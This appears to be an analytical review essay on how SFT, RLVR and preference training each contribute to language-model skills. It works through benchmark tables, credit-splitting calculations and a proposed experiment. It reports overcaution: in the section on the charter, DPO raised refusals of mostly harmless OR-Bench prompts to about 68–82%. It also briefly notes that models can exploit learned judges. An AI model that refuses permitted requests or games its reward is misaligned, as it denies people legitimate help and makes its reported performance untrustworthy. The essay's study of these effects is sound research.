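Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after RLVR using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while somewhat narrowing the range of problems it can solve. They also concluded that distillation could add new ways of reasoning.

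Verma reports the same pattern from much smaller runs. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (June 2026) got a different result in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* by starting much earlier. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints along the way, and trained copies of each checkpoint in three ways: RLVR alone, SFT on one worked solution per problem, and SFT followed by RLVR.

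After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR alone raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it beat SFT on pass@1 and roughly matched SFT followed by RLVR, even though the model saw no worked solutions. RLVR applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, as is usual, it greatly raised pass@32, and RLVR then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, so it had little left to discover during RLVR. On this account, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw comes from the training before RLVR rather than from RLVR itself.

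Some of the experiment's runs on the earliest checkpoints did not improve at all, and the reported scores exclude them. On the harder MATH problems, RLVR alone did worse than SFT until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the gain from RLVR. When SFT used about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, it beat RLVR on pass@8 and pass@32, which again favours demonstrations when they are plentiful.

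Thirty-two attempts are also too few to settle the dispute. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has about a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32. If RLVR raises the success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 97%, so pass@32 improves on a problem the base model could already solve. With 1,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly have solved it too. A rise in pass@32 therefore shows that RLVR helps beyond the first attempt, but it is weak evidence of a wholly new ability.

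The two studies may differ because their models had different starting points. A large modern base model has been trained on so much mathematics that it can solve most test problems given enough tries, so RLVR can hardly widen its range. A model trained on 4 billion tokens has far more left to learn. Either way, it would be unfair to hold only RLVR to the stricter standard, because GPT-3.5 showed the same trade-off after SFT and RLHF, with a large gain on the first attempt and a slight loss at 100 attempts.

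Bansal and colleagues also tested six benchmarks outside mathematics. SFT on mathematics lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while RLVR left it about the same. This favours RLVR for a developer who wants to improve one skill without damaging others, though SFT on a larger mixture of many subjects might not have caused the loss.

### A 36-point gain beside a one-point gain

A large gain from RLVR can also come from something simpler than reasoning. In November 2026 Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, reported on a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. They trained it on mathematics, structured outputs, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions. Its scores before and after reinforcement learning were:

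| Test | After SFT | After RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, school competition problems | 48.69 | 84.76 | +36.07 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.92 | 74.38 | +1.46 |
| AIME 2026 | 72.08 | 74.58 | +2.50 |
| HMMT November 2025, competition mathematics | 58.54 | 63.33 | +4.79 |
| HumanEval+, short programs | 88.66 | 88.54 | −0.12 |
| XQuAD-Indic, finding answers in a passage (F1) | 36.51 | 17.19 | −19.32 |

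The SFT scores are odd because AIME is much harder than MATH, and a model that solves 73% of AIME problems should not fail half of the MATH problems.

Raj and colleagues traced most of the difference to how often the models put their final answers in a box, as MATH answers are supposed to be. The SFT model did so in 55.2% of cases and the trained model in 91.6%. Boxed answers were right 91.1% of the time before training and 92.6% after. The increase in boxing alone would have raised the score by (0.916 − 0.552) × 91.1, or about 33 points, which is roughly 95% of the 34.8-point gain they measured when they pooled all 5,000 problems.

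They did not regrade the unboxed answers, so some may have been wrong or unfinished rather than badly presented. Still, the small changes on AIME make it likely that the SFT model could already solve most of the MATH problems. Competition mathematics probably did improve, but only modestly, since scores on all five competition tests in the study rose by 1 to 5 points.

The fall on XQuAD-Indic shows that rewarding only what a program checks can damage other skills. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer, and the share of answers in English on that test rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. A second version, trained with extra Indian-language tasks and a reward for using the right script, scored far better on the test but 9 points lower than the first on AIME 2025. When the team then trained this second version against an AI judge that read whole answers, its F1 score on XQuAD-Indic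 fell from 50.4 to 17.7 in 20 steps. The judge had been trained on preference pairs and may have favoured full explanations over the short extracts that the test requires. Preference training seriously damaged a skill in this case, though it was only one run.

The team first compared the trained model with the wrong SFT checkpoint, one from the previous pass through the data, then caught and corrected the error. Against that checkpoint, reinforcement learning appeared to add 40 points on AIME 2025 instead of 1.46. The mistake was easy to miss because nearly all the other baseline scores matched. An outsider reading only the published table could not have noticed that most of the apparent RLVR gain came from late SFT.

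### SFT as a floor for reinforcement learning

*Rufus-Air*, Amazon's recipe from September 2026, provides the strongest recent evidence for a large SFT stage. The team fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open 106-billion-parameter model, on 9.01 million examples. After SFT alone, the resulting model scored 90.8 on AIME 2025, against 84.2 for the version GLM's own developers released after reinforcement learning. It also led that version by 24 points on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, but trailed it by 5.7 on GPQA.

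According to the team, SFT gives the model the starting ability that reinforcement learning builds on. The model needs this because training scores its 16 attempts at a problem relative to one another, so it learns nothing when all 16 fail. For the same reason, the team removed reasoning problems that the current model never solved or solved more than 80% of the time.

RLVR then added less than it had in R1-Zero, and mostly where SFT had left room for improvement. Training on reasoning problems raised the GPQA score from 68.2 to 73.5, while AIME 2025 fell from 90.8 to 88.0. That drop is within the noise, since two runs of the same SFT checkpoint had differed by 4.6 points. Training on programming problems raised LiveCodeBench from 68.6 to 75.9 on the first attempt and from 85.1 to 87.4 in eight attempts. The smaller gain at eight attempts fits the view that RLVR mainly improves reliability.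 Training on instructions spread over several conversation turns produced the largest gain, raising one test score from 31.1 to 55.8. Programs checked some of those answers and an AI judge checked the rest.

We can't calculate SFT's share of the improvement from these figures, because the team compared its SFT checkpoint with another finished model instead of the base model. The SFT examples also included solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, so part of the checkpoint's performance comes indirectly from those models' RLVR training.

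Preference training came last and used an open reward model and no new human labels. It raised the score for difficult chat prompts from 83.1 to 89.1 and for creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0. Scores on the mathematics and instruction tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. These results seem to fit the common claim about preference training, but the team had chosen the prompts carefully. When the team tried a more varied set, the reward model scored the answers unreliably, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. In Olmo 3, preference training came before RLVR and nearly tripled the AIME 2025 score, so the order of the training stages may matter too.

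### Leaving preference training out

Verma writes that preference tuning is "often skipped entirely" for reasoning and agent work with checkable results. The argument is that a developer who can check whether an answer is right doesn't need a learned judge, which a model can exploit. In Verma's usual approach, the developer starts with a model that already follows instructions, runs a short round of SFT if necessary, and then goes straight to RLVR.

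This is useful testimony about what practitioners do, but weak evidence of how much preference training contributes. It comes from one author working with one to eight graphics processors, and the handbook doesn't report how many teams skip the stage. More importantly, every run in the handbook starts from an instruction-following model that another developer had already post-trained. That post-training usually includes preference training, so a team that skips the stage may still benefit from it.

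Verma also keeps the preference stage for the web agent, the only agent in the handbook that deals with real users. It goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning because it has to behave acceptably as well as complete the task. The preferences come from the results of automatic safety checks, so even here the preference stage doesn't depend on people ranking answers.

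## Apertus 1.5: preference training without human raters

A developer who skips preference training never finds out what it would have added after RLVR. The Swiss Apertus project ran both and published a checkpoint after each. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). The model has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), published in October, gives the scores for every training stage.

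Both sizes went through SFT, then RLVR, then DPO:

- SFT used 3.7 million text conversations, about a quarter of them mathematics and reasoning and a fifth code and tool use, plus a larger set of conversations about images.
- RLVR used about 349,000 problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction following.
- DPO used about 246,000 prompts.

The 8B model then had a short fourth stage, which trained it to follow the project's published charter of principles.

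### Qwen models as judges

Xu and colleagues took the DPO prompts from the set Ai2 built for Olmo 3 Instruct and discarded its answers and labels. About 17% of the prompts were about programming, 14% about science and 11% about mathematics, and 15% set exact requirements for the answer, so more than half of the preference data was about specific skills. Safety prompts made up 11%, and most of the rest was general conversation.

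The team built its pairs in two ways. For *offline* DPO, 24 open models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered every prompt once. Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Each score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so 60% on "4" and 40% on "5" gave 4.4. The answer with the highest average across the four criteria became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer.

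These pairs were very lopsided, with preferred answers scoring 4.90 on average and rejected ones 1.13. A single 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 38% of the rejected answers. The judge also rated its own answers, which made up 22% of the preferred ones, and the team could not rule out that it favoured them.

In *online* DPO, the model being trained writes the answers. The 8B model wrote 12 answers to each prompt, and a smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored them for helpfulness alone. Each update used the best and worst of the 12 as a pair, and the updated model then wrote the answers for the next batch. The 8B release used only online DPO. The 70B release used offline DPO, then online DPO with eight answers per prompt, because online DPO alone had made its answers short and brittle.

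The project collected no new human ratings for either method, though human feedback may have shaped the Qwen judges earlier, and users of a public chatbot wrote some of the prompts.

The judge's instructions for rating helpfulness also asked for correctness. An answer with significant errors was to get the lowest score, however thorough it was. On RM-Bench, a set of answers labelled as better or worse, Qwen3.6-27B ranked the better answer higher in 84% of mathematics cases and 79% of programming cases. Online DPO on a mathematics prompt was therefore quite similar to RLVR with a less reliable checker.

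If the model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer among 12 is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. If the judge recognises that answer, training on the pair teaches the model mathematics. If all 12 are wrong, the judge can still pick the least bad one, whereas RLVR would provide no training signal.

### Gains from RLVR and DPO

| Test | 8B: SFT | RLVR | DPO | Charter | 70B: SFT | RLVR | DPO |
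|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | 40.1 | 43.0 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| MATH, competition problems | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 67.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 68.2 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| MBPP, short programs, one attempt | 48.6 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 56.4 | 62.2 |
| HumanEval, short programs, ten attempts | 85.3 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 88.6 |
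| BFCL v3, tool use | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 48.2 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Average of 37 tests | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |

DPO added 5.5 points to the average at 8B and 5.9 at 70B, while RLVR added 2.0 and 3.1. DPO improved scores outside chat, which suggests that preference data affects more than style. It raised MATH by 4.9 and 7.0 points, close to RLVR's 4.5 and 7.8, and did much better than RLVR on MMLU-Pro at both sizes.

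The tool-use gain is harder to explain. DPO added about 13 points at both model sizes, even though the DPO prompts had no tool-use category and the team left tool-use tasks out of RLVR. Perhaps the models became more reliable at following instructions in general.

DPO also made some results worse. It lowered the 70B model's BBH score by 8.5 points, and both models solved fewer HumanEval problems when given ten attempts at each. The HumanEval drop fits the earlier finding that preference training makes a model's attempts more alike.

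Some of DPO's lead over RLVR comes from style. In four of the 37 tests, a language model compares or grades the answers: AlpacaEval, two versions of a chat test called Arena-Hard, and a test of agreement with the charter. Two other scores fell steeply after RLVR and recovered after DPO. At 8B, CommonsenseQA went from 50.8 to 27.6 and then to 75.5. At 70B, CulturalBench went from 75.6 to 55.3 and then to 77.1. Both tests are scored from the probabilities a model gives the options, not from a written answer, so RLVR may have disturbed those probabilities without erasing any knowledge. The recovery was still counted as a gain from DPO.

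Recalculating the average gains without these tests makes a considerable difference:

| Tests counted | 8B: RLVR | DPO | 70B: RLVR | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Without the four chat and charter tests | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Also without the test that fell and recovered | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

In the last row, the two stages are about equally useful. That is still evidence against the idea that preference data changes only style, but it doesn't show that DPO is the better way to teach skills.

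The two stages also differed in scale. For the 8B model, RLVR trained on roughly one million attempts, and scores were still rising when it stopped. Online DPO used 242,688 prompts with 12 answers each, or about 2.9 million answers. A longer RLVR stage would probably have raised scores further and left less for DPO to improve.

These tables don't show how much SFT contributed because they start after it. Xu and colleagues also tested the base models, but with different prompts. The 8B base model scored 66.2 on GSM8K with five worked examples and no chat format, while the SFT model scored 77.0 with eight worked examples in a chat format. Some of that 10.8-point difference may come from the prompts.

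A separate experiment on the 8B model partly shows what skill examples can do. The team ran SFT twice on the same conversations, with and without written-out reasoning before the answers. The model trained with reasoning, when allowed to reason at test time, scored 7 to 18 points higher in mathematics. But it scored 12 to 14 points lower on two tests of instruction following, mostly because about a quarter of its reasoning got stuck in repetition and never reached an answer. One choice about the SFT data can therefore change a skill more than a whole later stage does.

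### Gains on the held-out tests

The team used the 37 tests while developing its recipe, so the gains on them could partly reflect choices that happened to suit those tests. It kept six others aside and never looked at them when choosing checkpoints. The table shows how many points each stage added on those:

| Held-out test | 8B: RLVR | DPO | 70B: RLVR | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval, admission and professional exams | +1.8 | +10.0 | +11.0 | +1.4 |
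| ARC-Challenge, school science | +5.6 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| GPQA, graduate science | +0.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K-Platinum, school mathematics | +1.5 | +1.6 | +2.5 | −3.8 |
| mLogiQA, logic in ten languages | +2.1 | −2.3 | −2.5 | +5.5 |
| ARC in 31 languages | +0.6 | +2.7 | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| Average | +2.0 | +2.4 | +2.5 | +0.7 |

DPO's large lead is gone. At 8B, it added 2.4 points against RLVR's 2.0, and at 70B it added only 0.7 against 2.5.

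One test, AGIEval, accounts for much of this pattern. Its score jumped by 10 or 11 points once at each model size, during DPO at 8B and during RLVR at 70B. Without AGIEval, RLVR added 2.0 points at 8B and 0.8 at 70B, and DPO added 0.9 and 0.6. A jump that large from either kind of training suggests that the models changed how they presented or chose their answers, and they probably didn't learn the subjects of the exams.

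The result also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. The team repeated four of the six tests with reasoning switched on. With reasoning, RLVR added 1.1 points at 8B and 4.3 at 70B, while DPO added 1.6 and 2.9. The 70B model's gain from DPO was four times as large as without reasoning, though on a slightly different set of tests.

The held-out set doesn't test programming, chat, tool use or following exact instructions, and DPO's gains were largest in chat and tool use. DPO could have gained less on the held-out set because the recipe was fitted to the development tests, or because the held-out tests cover subjects where DPO helps less. Both stages probably add a point or two on unfamiliar exam questions, but results vary too much across the six tests for us to determine which stage adds more.

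### Splitting the credit for instruction following

DPO always comes after RLVR in the stage tables, so the tables can't show what DPO would have done alone. For instruction following, Xu and colleagues also applied DPO directly to the 8B model after SFT. They tested the results on IFEval and on Multi-IF, which makes similar checks over several turns of conversation in eight languages.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
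|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RLVR | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RLVR, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

On IFEval, online DPO adds 5.9 points without RLVR and 3.8 points after it. RLVR adds 5.6 points without DPO, and a model with both scores 3.5 points more than a model with DPO alone. If the two separate gains had added up, the final score would have been 91.7 instead of 89.6. The 2.1-point shortfall is improvement that either stage could have made on its own.

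Neither 5.9 nor 3.8 is the one true contribution of DPO. A common way to settle on a single number is the Shapley value, from game theory. It takes each contributor's added value in every order in which the contributors could have joined, and averages the results. Write $v$ for the IFEval score with a given set of stages after SFT. With two stages there are two orders, so

$$\phi_{\text{DPO}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{DPO})-v(\text{none})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{RLVR})\big]=\tfrac12(5.9+3.8)=4.85$$

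$$\phi_{\text{RLVR}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{RLVR})-v(\text{none})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{DPO})\big]=\tfrac12(5.6+3.5)=4.55$$

The two values add up to 9.4, the whole gain from 80.2 to 89.6. By this measure, a judge's opinion of helpfulness contributed as much as a program that checked the requirements, even though the test is also scored by a program. This is surprising because the team took some of the RLVR requirements from IFEval itself.

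The method of dividing credit matters even more on Multi-IF. When gains are counted in the order of training, RLVR added 9.0 points and DPO added 1.5, so DPO gets 14% of the credit. The Shapley values, calculated from the same models and scores, are 6.05 for RLVR and 4.45 for DPO, which gives DPO 42%.

There are a few reasons not to lean on the decimals:

- IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a score near 86% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference between 4.85 and 4.55 is well within the noise.
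- The DPO-only run used eight answers per prompt, while the run after RLVR used 12. With 12, DPO alone might have scored higher. Every extra point would move half a point of credit from RLVR to DPO.
- The Shapley value assumes that the final score depends on which stages a model went through and not on their order. The team reported no run with DPO first and RLVR second, so that assumption is untested here.

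All five versions of the model had the same SFT, so the calculation can't give SFT a share.

### Why offline DPO left IFEval unchanged

Online DPO raised the IFEval score by 5.9 points. Offline DPO, starting from the same checkpoint and using almost the same prompts, lowered it by 0.2. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on training with the model's own answers. They don't test why, but the preference pairs suggest an explanation.

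For a prompt that asks for exactly three bullet points, an offline pair might contain a polished answer from a very large model and a muddled one from a tiny model. These answers differ in vocabulary, fluency, layout and accuracy, so the number of bullets is a small part of the difference. Apertus already followed the instructions in 80% of IFEval prompts after SFT, so it rarely wrote anything as bad as the rejected answer. An online pair might contain two of Apertus's own answers, one with three bullets and one with four, that are otherwise much alike, so the main difference between them is a mistake that Apertus actually makes.

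The loss function makes this worse. The team's offline version of DPO divides each log-probability by the length of the answer, so the value inside the sigmoid is

$$m=\beta\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right)$$

where $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the two log-probability differences from the DPO loss, $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected answers, and $\beta$ is 25. Suppose training makes the tokens of the preferred answer about 4% more likely on average and those of the rejected answer about 4% less likely. Then $m$ is about $25\times(0.04+0.04)=2$ and, as in the cold-start example, little of the loss is left to remove. A slight shift towards the general style of large models is enough for that, so the pair puts little further pressure on the model to count bullets. In an online pair, both answers are in the model's own style.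 A general shift in style makes both more likely or both less likely, and $m$ stays near zero until the model changes the thing that differs.

A programming error provides some accidental evidence. In an earlier set of online runs, the answers came from the model as it stood at the start of training and not from its current version. The best of those runs still raised the IFEval score from 71.7 to 77.8, while offline DPO from the same checkpoint reached only 72.6. So it seems to matter more that the answers are the model's own than that they are fresh. (The online and offline runs also had different judges and settings.)

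Offline DPO did improve this skill on another early 8B checkpoint, raising the IFEval score from 78.2 to 80.8, though online DPO reached 83.9.

At 70B, the team needed offline DPO for a different reason. RLVR had shortened the model's chat answers from 367 tokens to 253 on average. In a trial that started from that checkpoint, each version of DPO alone had quite different effects:

| Measure | After RLVR | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
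|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | 35.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | 43.5 | 52.7 | 47.2 |
| Answer length in tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 |

Apart from tool use, the results in the offline column largely fit the common claim. A judge rates the model's answers much higher, while its knowledge and mathematics get slightly worse. A team that had tried only offline training could have concluded that preference training is mostly cosmetic. The released 70B model went through offline DPO and then online DPO at half the learning rate used in the trial, and that combination raised its MATH score by 7 points.

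### The charter and the rise in refusals

The last training stage at 8B explicitly addressed values, using the charter from the model's first version. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the first version was trained on both the charter and scores from existing reward models. For version 1.5, the model answered 8,354 prompts about sensitive subjects. Qwen3.6-27B read each answer alongside the charter and wrote advice on how to bring the answer closer to it. The team then added this advice to the prompt, recorded how it changed the probabilities the model gave to its own answer, and trained the model to produce the changed probabilities without the advice.

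This stage took two hours. It raised the score for agreement with the charter by 9.9 points and AlpacaEval by 10.0, but lowered MATH by 3.2 and the held-out average by 0.9. DPO had already raised the agreement score by 22.5 points, although its judge did not have the charter.

The 70B release lacks this stage because the stage seemed to damage the model's mathematical ability in early trials. After the release, the team traced the problem to a mismatch in tokenizer settings between two training runs. With the settings fixed, the stage did little harm and raised agreement with the charter by 2.4 points.

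DPO changed refusals more than anything else. OR-Bench contains requests that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. On its hardest prompts, the models refused this often:

| Model | SFT | RLVR | DPO | Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 3.6% | 7.6% | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| 70B | 2.9% | 24.7% | 67.6% | none |

Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues treat the trend, but not the exact rates, as meaningful. Still, a 71-point rise in refusals at 8B is a serious problem for anyone with a legitimate question about poisons or computer security. The average of 37 tests doesn't include refusals, so a reader who looks only at that average would see an improvement.

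The team doesn't trace the cause. The safety prompts in the DPO data are an obvious possible cause. If the judge usually preferred refusals of truly dangerous requests, the model may have learned to refuse any request that sounded similar. But that can't explain why RLVR, which had no safety prompts, raised the 70B model's rate by more than 20 points.

The common claim is right about refusals. Preference training did far more than SFT to teach Apertus what to refuse, though it also made the model refuse too broadly. In Tülu 3, by contrast, SFT taught most of the refusals and DPO weakened them. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million text conversations in Apertus's SFT data were refusal examples, which left much more for the later stages to teach.

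## An experiment that would measure each share

To settle the common claim, researchers would have to train one base model with every combination of SFT, preference training and RLVR, then compare the results. There are eight combinations, counting the untouched base model. Ai2, DeepSeek and the Apertus project each published only some of them.

*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) covers six of the eight for a single skill. Its researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn word problems about decisions made in stages, such as how much stock to order each week, into working code. The table gives the percentage of 132 test problems that each version solved on its first attempt:

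| Later training | Without SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 34.1 |
| DPO | 18.9 | 40.2 |
| RLVR | 23.5 | 58.3 |

RLVR added 14.4 points on its own and 24.2 after SFT, while DPO added 9.8 on its own and 6.1 after SFT.

With all eight scores, researchers could calculate an average effect for each stage. Write $v(s,p,r)$ for the score, where each letter is 1 if the model went through SFT, preference training or RLVR, and 0 if it didn't. The average effect of preference training is

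$$E_P=\frac14\sum_{s,r\in\{0,1\}}\big[v(s,1,r)-v(s,0,r)\big]$$

The interaction between two stages is their joint gain minus the sum of their separate gains. For SFT and RLVR in the table, it is 58.3 − 34.1 − 23.5 + 9.1, or 9.8 points, which is 13 problems. For SFT and DPO, it is −3.7 points, or five problems, and could easily be due to chance. The Shapley calculation used for Apertus would also work with eight scores, and could then give SFT a share.

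These six results are an imperfect test of the common claim. The starting model had already been through Alibaba's post-training. The DPO pairs came from the model trained with SFT, even for the run without SFT. A program picked the correct answer in each pair, so DPO and RLVR both learned from automated checks of correctness, and neither used human judgments.

### Orders, sizes and seeds

Three stages allow 16 training paths if order counts. The most useful ones put SFT first, followed by preference training and RLVR in either order, because developers use both orders. Adding the versions that leave out one or two stages gives nine paths besides the base model.

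The order of training stages can matter a lot. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied distillation in which a small model writes its own answers and a larger one grades every token. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with RLVR started this stage at 38.5% and finished at 28.4%. A copy given a short round of SFT instead of RLVR reached 35.4%. A table of gains would show a large improvement from RLVR but not the harm it did to the next stage.

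The experiment needs at least two model sizes because Yang found that SFT narrowed the range of a model's stories more than DPO did at 7 billion parameters, but DPO narrowed it more at 13 billion.

Repeating every path with three random seeds would be enough for fairly precise averages. Suppose repeated runs of one path vary with a standard deviation of one point. A comparison of two paths would then have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The average effect of a stage uses all eight combinations, 12 runs with the stage and 12 without, so its standard error would be about 0.4. (Paths that share an earlier checkpoint are not fully independent, so the real figure would differ somewhat.)

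### Human, AI and random labels

Every path that includes preference training should be run separately with each of three sets of labels for the same answer pairs. Each label marks one answer as better, and the labels come from people in one set, an AI judge in another, and coin flips in the third. This makes 21 models for each seed and size, or 126 in all.

The difference in results between human and random labels would show how much the judgements contributed. Any gain with random labels would come from the training procedure itself. Comparing the results from human and AI labels would show whether the judgements had to come from people.

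The coin has to be fair. As *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) points out, flipping 10% or 30% of labels tests resistance to noise, while flipping each with probability 0.5 removes the signal altogether. In DPO, the expected loss on such a pair is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the value inside the sigmoid. This is 0.69 when $m$ is 0 and 1.13 when $m$ is 2 or −2, so on average training pushes the model back towards having no preference. DPO with random labels should therefore change little, apart from what the model memorises about individual pairs.

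Reinforcement learning is less predictable. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is contamination. The Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so it had probably seen many of them in pretraining. Another explanation is format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that on a cleaner test, performance on the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

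Neither explanation covers everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B identical answers to newly generated arithmetic problems, with identical random rewards. With one set of answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The proposed experiment should therefore report averages over seeds, never the best run, and the random arms may need far more than three seeds. RLVR also needs a random-reward control, because its gain could include the same effect.

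Two of the three label sets already exist for some data. In *RLTHF* (2025), DPO on human labels beat the SFT model in 60.2% of comparisons for Reddit summaries, and DPO on GPT-4o's labels did so in 59.2%. For a dataset of conversations, the figures were 55.7% and 49.2%, so the AI labels gave no improvement. AI labels did worse in this paper than in Google's, where they tied with human labels. A mix of AI labels and a small number of carefully chosen human labels did better than either alone, so it would be a sensible fourth arm.

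The topics of the preference pairs matter as much as the choice of labelers. If SFT uses mathematics and code while preference training uses conversation, the results will suggest that preference training teaches style. All three stages should use the same prompts, perhaps half of them on skills with checkable answers, and the labelers should be able to judge those answers.

The pairs should also come from the model in training, given how much that mattered for Apertus. Preference training starts from four different points (the base model, SFT, RLVR, and SFT with RLVR), so two model sizes need eight sets of pairs. At 10,000 pairs per set and the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, the human labels would cost about $104,000, and expert labels would cost far more. Generating answers is cheap by comparison, so researchers could follow *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*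 (2026) by generating many answers to each prompt and paying to label only the most informative pairs. They would have to choose the pairs before anyone labels them, so that all the arms get the same ones.

### Equal examples, dollars, tokens or compute

Suppose each stage gets the same 10,000 prompts, an answer takes 500 tokens, and RLVR makes 16 attempts at each problem:

| | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
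|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers used in training | 10,000 | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| Answer tokens | 5 million | 10 million | 80 million |
| What people supply | Written answers | Choices between answers | Answer keys |

If RLVR and SFT use the same number of prompts, RLVR trains on 16 times as many tokens. Matching the number of tokens instead limits RLVR to 625 problems. Matching computing time would give a third split, since RLVR took about eight times as long as DPO on the same machines in the dynamic programming study.

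Equalizing spending would change the comparison between human and AI labels most. At Banerjee's prices, the AI arm would get roughly 70 to 130 times as many pairs. Equal spending would show which label a developer should buy, but researchers need equal numbers of pairs to tell which is more informative. Both comparisons are valid, and the common claim could refer to either. Equal prompts are the best choice for the main experiment because they leave the kind of training signal as the main difference. Researchers could then repeat a few paths with equal spending, as the budget study did for SFT and preferences.

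### Tuning each arm

Using the same settings for every method usually favours one of them. In the five-path study of opinions described below, the learning rate for SFT was 40 times the rate for DPO. The dynamic programming study reports identical hyperparameters for all its versions, so some of the gaps between them may reflect settings that suited SFT.

The best setting can also depend on the test. For a variant of DPO, *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that raising $\beta$ first improved and then lowered the AlpacaEval score, while TruthfulQA results got clearly worse. The choice of algorithm can matter more than the quality of the labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with 30% of the labels flipped, and a judge preferred its answers to those of a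 model trained by ordinary DPO with clean labels 55.1% of the time.

Each arm should therefore get the same number of trial runs, with settings chosen on development tests by a rule fixed in advance. The reported results should come from new seeds, because the search will tend to favor lucky runs, especially among those trained on random labels.

### What to measure

The choice of outcome can decide the answer. In *WaferSAGE* (2026), a study of models that describe defects in silicon wafers, reinforcement learning supplied about 0.4% of the total gain according to an AI judge and roughly 29% according to a rule-based score. The experiment needs several outcomes, reported separately:

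- **First attempts and many attempts.** Pass@k should go up to at least 256. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), RLVR improved a Tülu model's results on competition mathematics with 16 attempts but made them worse with 256.
- **Held-out benchmarks.** The problems should be newer than the base model, and a base model with public pretraining data would let researchers check for leaks.
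- **Long agent tasks.** A rise in reliability from 98% to 99% per step barely shows on a short test, but it raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 13% to 37%.
- **Blind human comparison.** Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and the order should vary.
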